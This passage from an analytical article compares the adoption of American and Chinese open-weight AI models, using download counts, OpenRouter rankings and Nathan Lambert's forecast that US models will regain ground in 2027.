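Thinking Machines' Inkling must therefore have ranked lower than 19th, although it had been available for almost three months. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash needed about one month to take over a quarter of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter. Inkling had no obvious advantage for OpenRouter's price-conscious customers, since it was very large and GLM-5.2 was better at command-line work. The ranking also doesn't count any customers who use Inkling through Thinking Machines' own Tinker service. Lambert expected the smaller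 version to be more popular, because it is a better size for automating specific tasks.

Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October, so users have had only seven weeks to switch to it. To score 1 on RAM against the spring reference counts, Beam would have needed about 220,000 downloads in its first 30 days. GLM-5 had 4.4 million. Beam's permissive licence should help adoption. Reflection also agreed in May to supply models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War, according to Forlini. If those agencies run Beam on closed networks, thousands of officials could use it with few downloads.

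### Why cumulative downloads are a poor test of switching

In March 2026, Chinese models were about 427 million cumulative downloads ahead of American ones. If American models had then started to gain 50 million more downloads a month than Chinese ones, a chart of cumulative downloads would still have shown China ahead for about 8.5 months (427 / 50).

Even that example is optimistic for American models. In the year to March, Chinese models gained about 42 million more downloads a month than American ones, so a 50-million monthly advantage for American models would require a swing of 92 million in monthly downloads. A gradual change is more realistic. If China's monthly advantage started at 40 million and shrank by 10 million each month, American models would draw level in monthly downloads in the fifth month and move ahead in the sixth, but they wouldn't lead in cumulative downloads until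 the fifteenth.

The same delay occurred with Mistral. Europe's share of new derivatives had been falling since January 2024, but DeepSeek did not pass Mistral in cumulative downloads until January 2026. Monthly downloads and each family's share of new derivatives would show a move away from Qwen much sooner. Both are noisy from month to month, so a change should last at least a quarter before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

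### Lambert's forecast for 2027

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert predicted that the United States would slowly regain ground in open-model adoption from early 2027. He argued that the trend had already begun to turn but that China's momentum would take a long time to slow and reverse. He pointed to Google's Gemma 4, which he called a wild success, and to Nvidia's Nemotron and Arcee's models. He also expected Chinese developers to run short of money before others, possibly by late 2026, and this to hurt their models three to nine months later.

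The supply of American models has improved since then. Lambert calculates that Ergo is about six months behind the best closed models. American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in the first quarter of 2027. Politics may also encourage companies to switch. Lambert thinks that American users could lose access to Chinese open-weight models after a single cyberattack that uses one, and a company that shares this worry has a reason to switch early.

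Much of the case against the forecast also comes from Lambert. On 14 November he called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback because Huang's large-scale funding of open models "will very likely dry up". He also agreed with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, that American developers of open models lack talent more than money, since most of the best people work at the closed laboratories. In late October he expected the next large Chinese models, perhaps GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5, within two or three months, and their release could undo much of what Ergo achieved.

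A bigger problem is that the new American flagships are the wrong sizes to change the download totals much. gpt-oss-120b, one of the most successful releases Lambert and Brand have measured, averaged about 3.6 million downloads a month in its first half-year. Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026, about 43 times as many. The forecast therefore depends mostly on small models, above all Gemma. In Hugging Face's summer count, Google's models had only about a fifth as many downloads as Qwen's, so Lambert's July statement that Gemma was matching Qwen in adoption can't be true of the families as a whole. He may have meant the newest models of similar size.

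Lambert has reasons to hope he is right, but "regain ground" is a modest claim. American models had 32% of the downloads added in the year to March 2026, and a rise to 35% would count as regaining ground. Their share of new downloads has perhaps a 60% chance of being higher in the first half of 2027 than in the first half of 2026. They have a less than 5% chance of passing Chinese models in cumulative downloads by the end of 2027, because the gap has almost certainly grown since March 2026.
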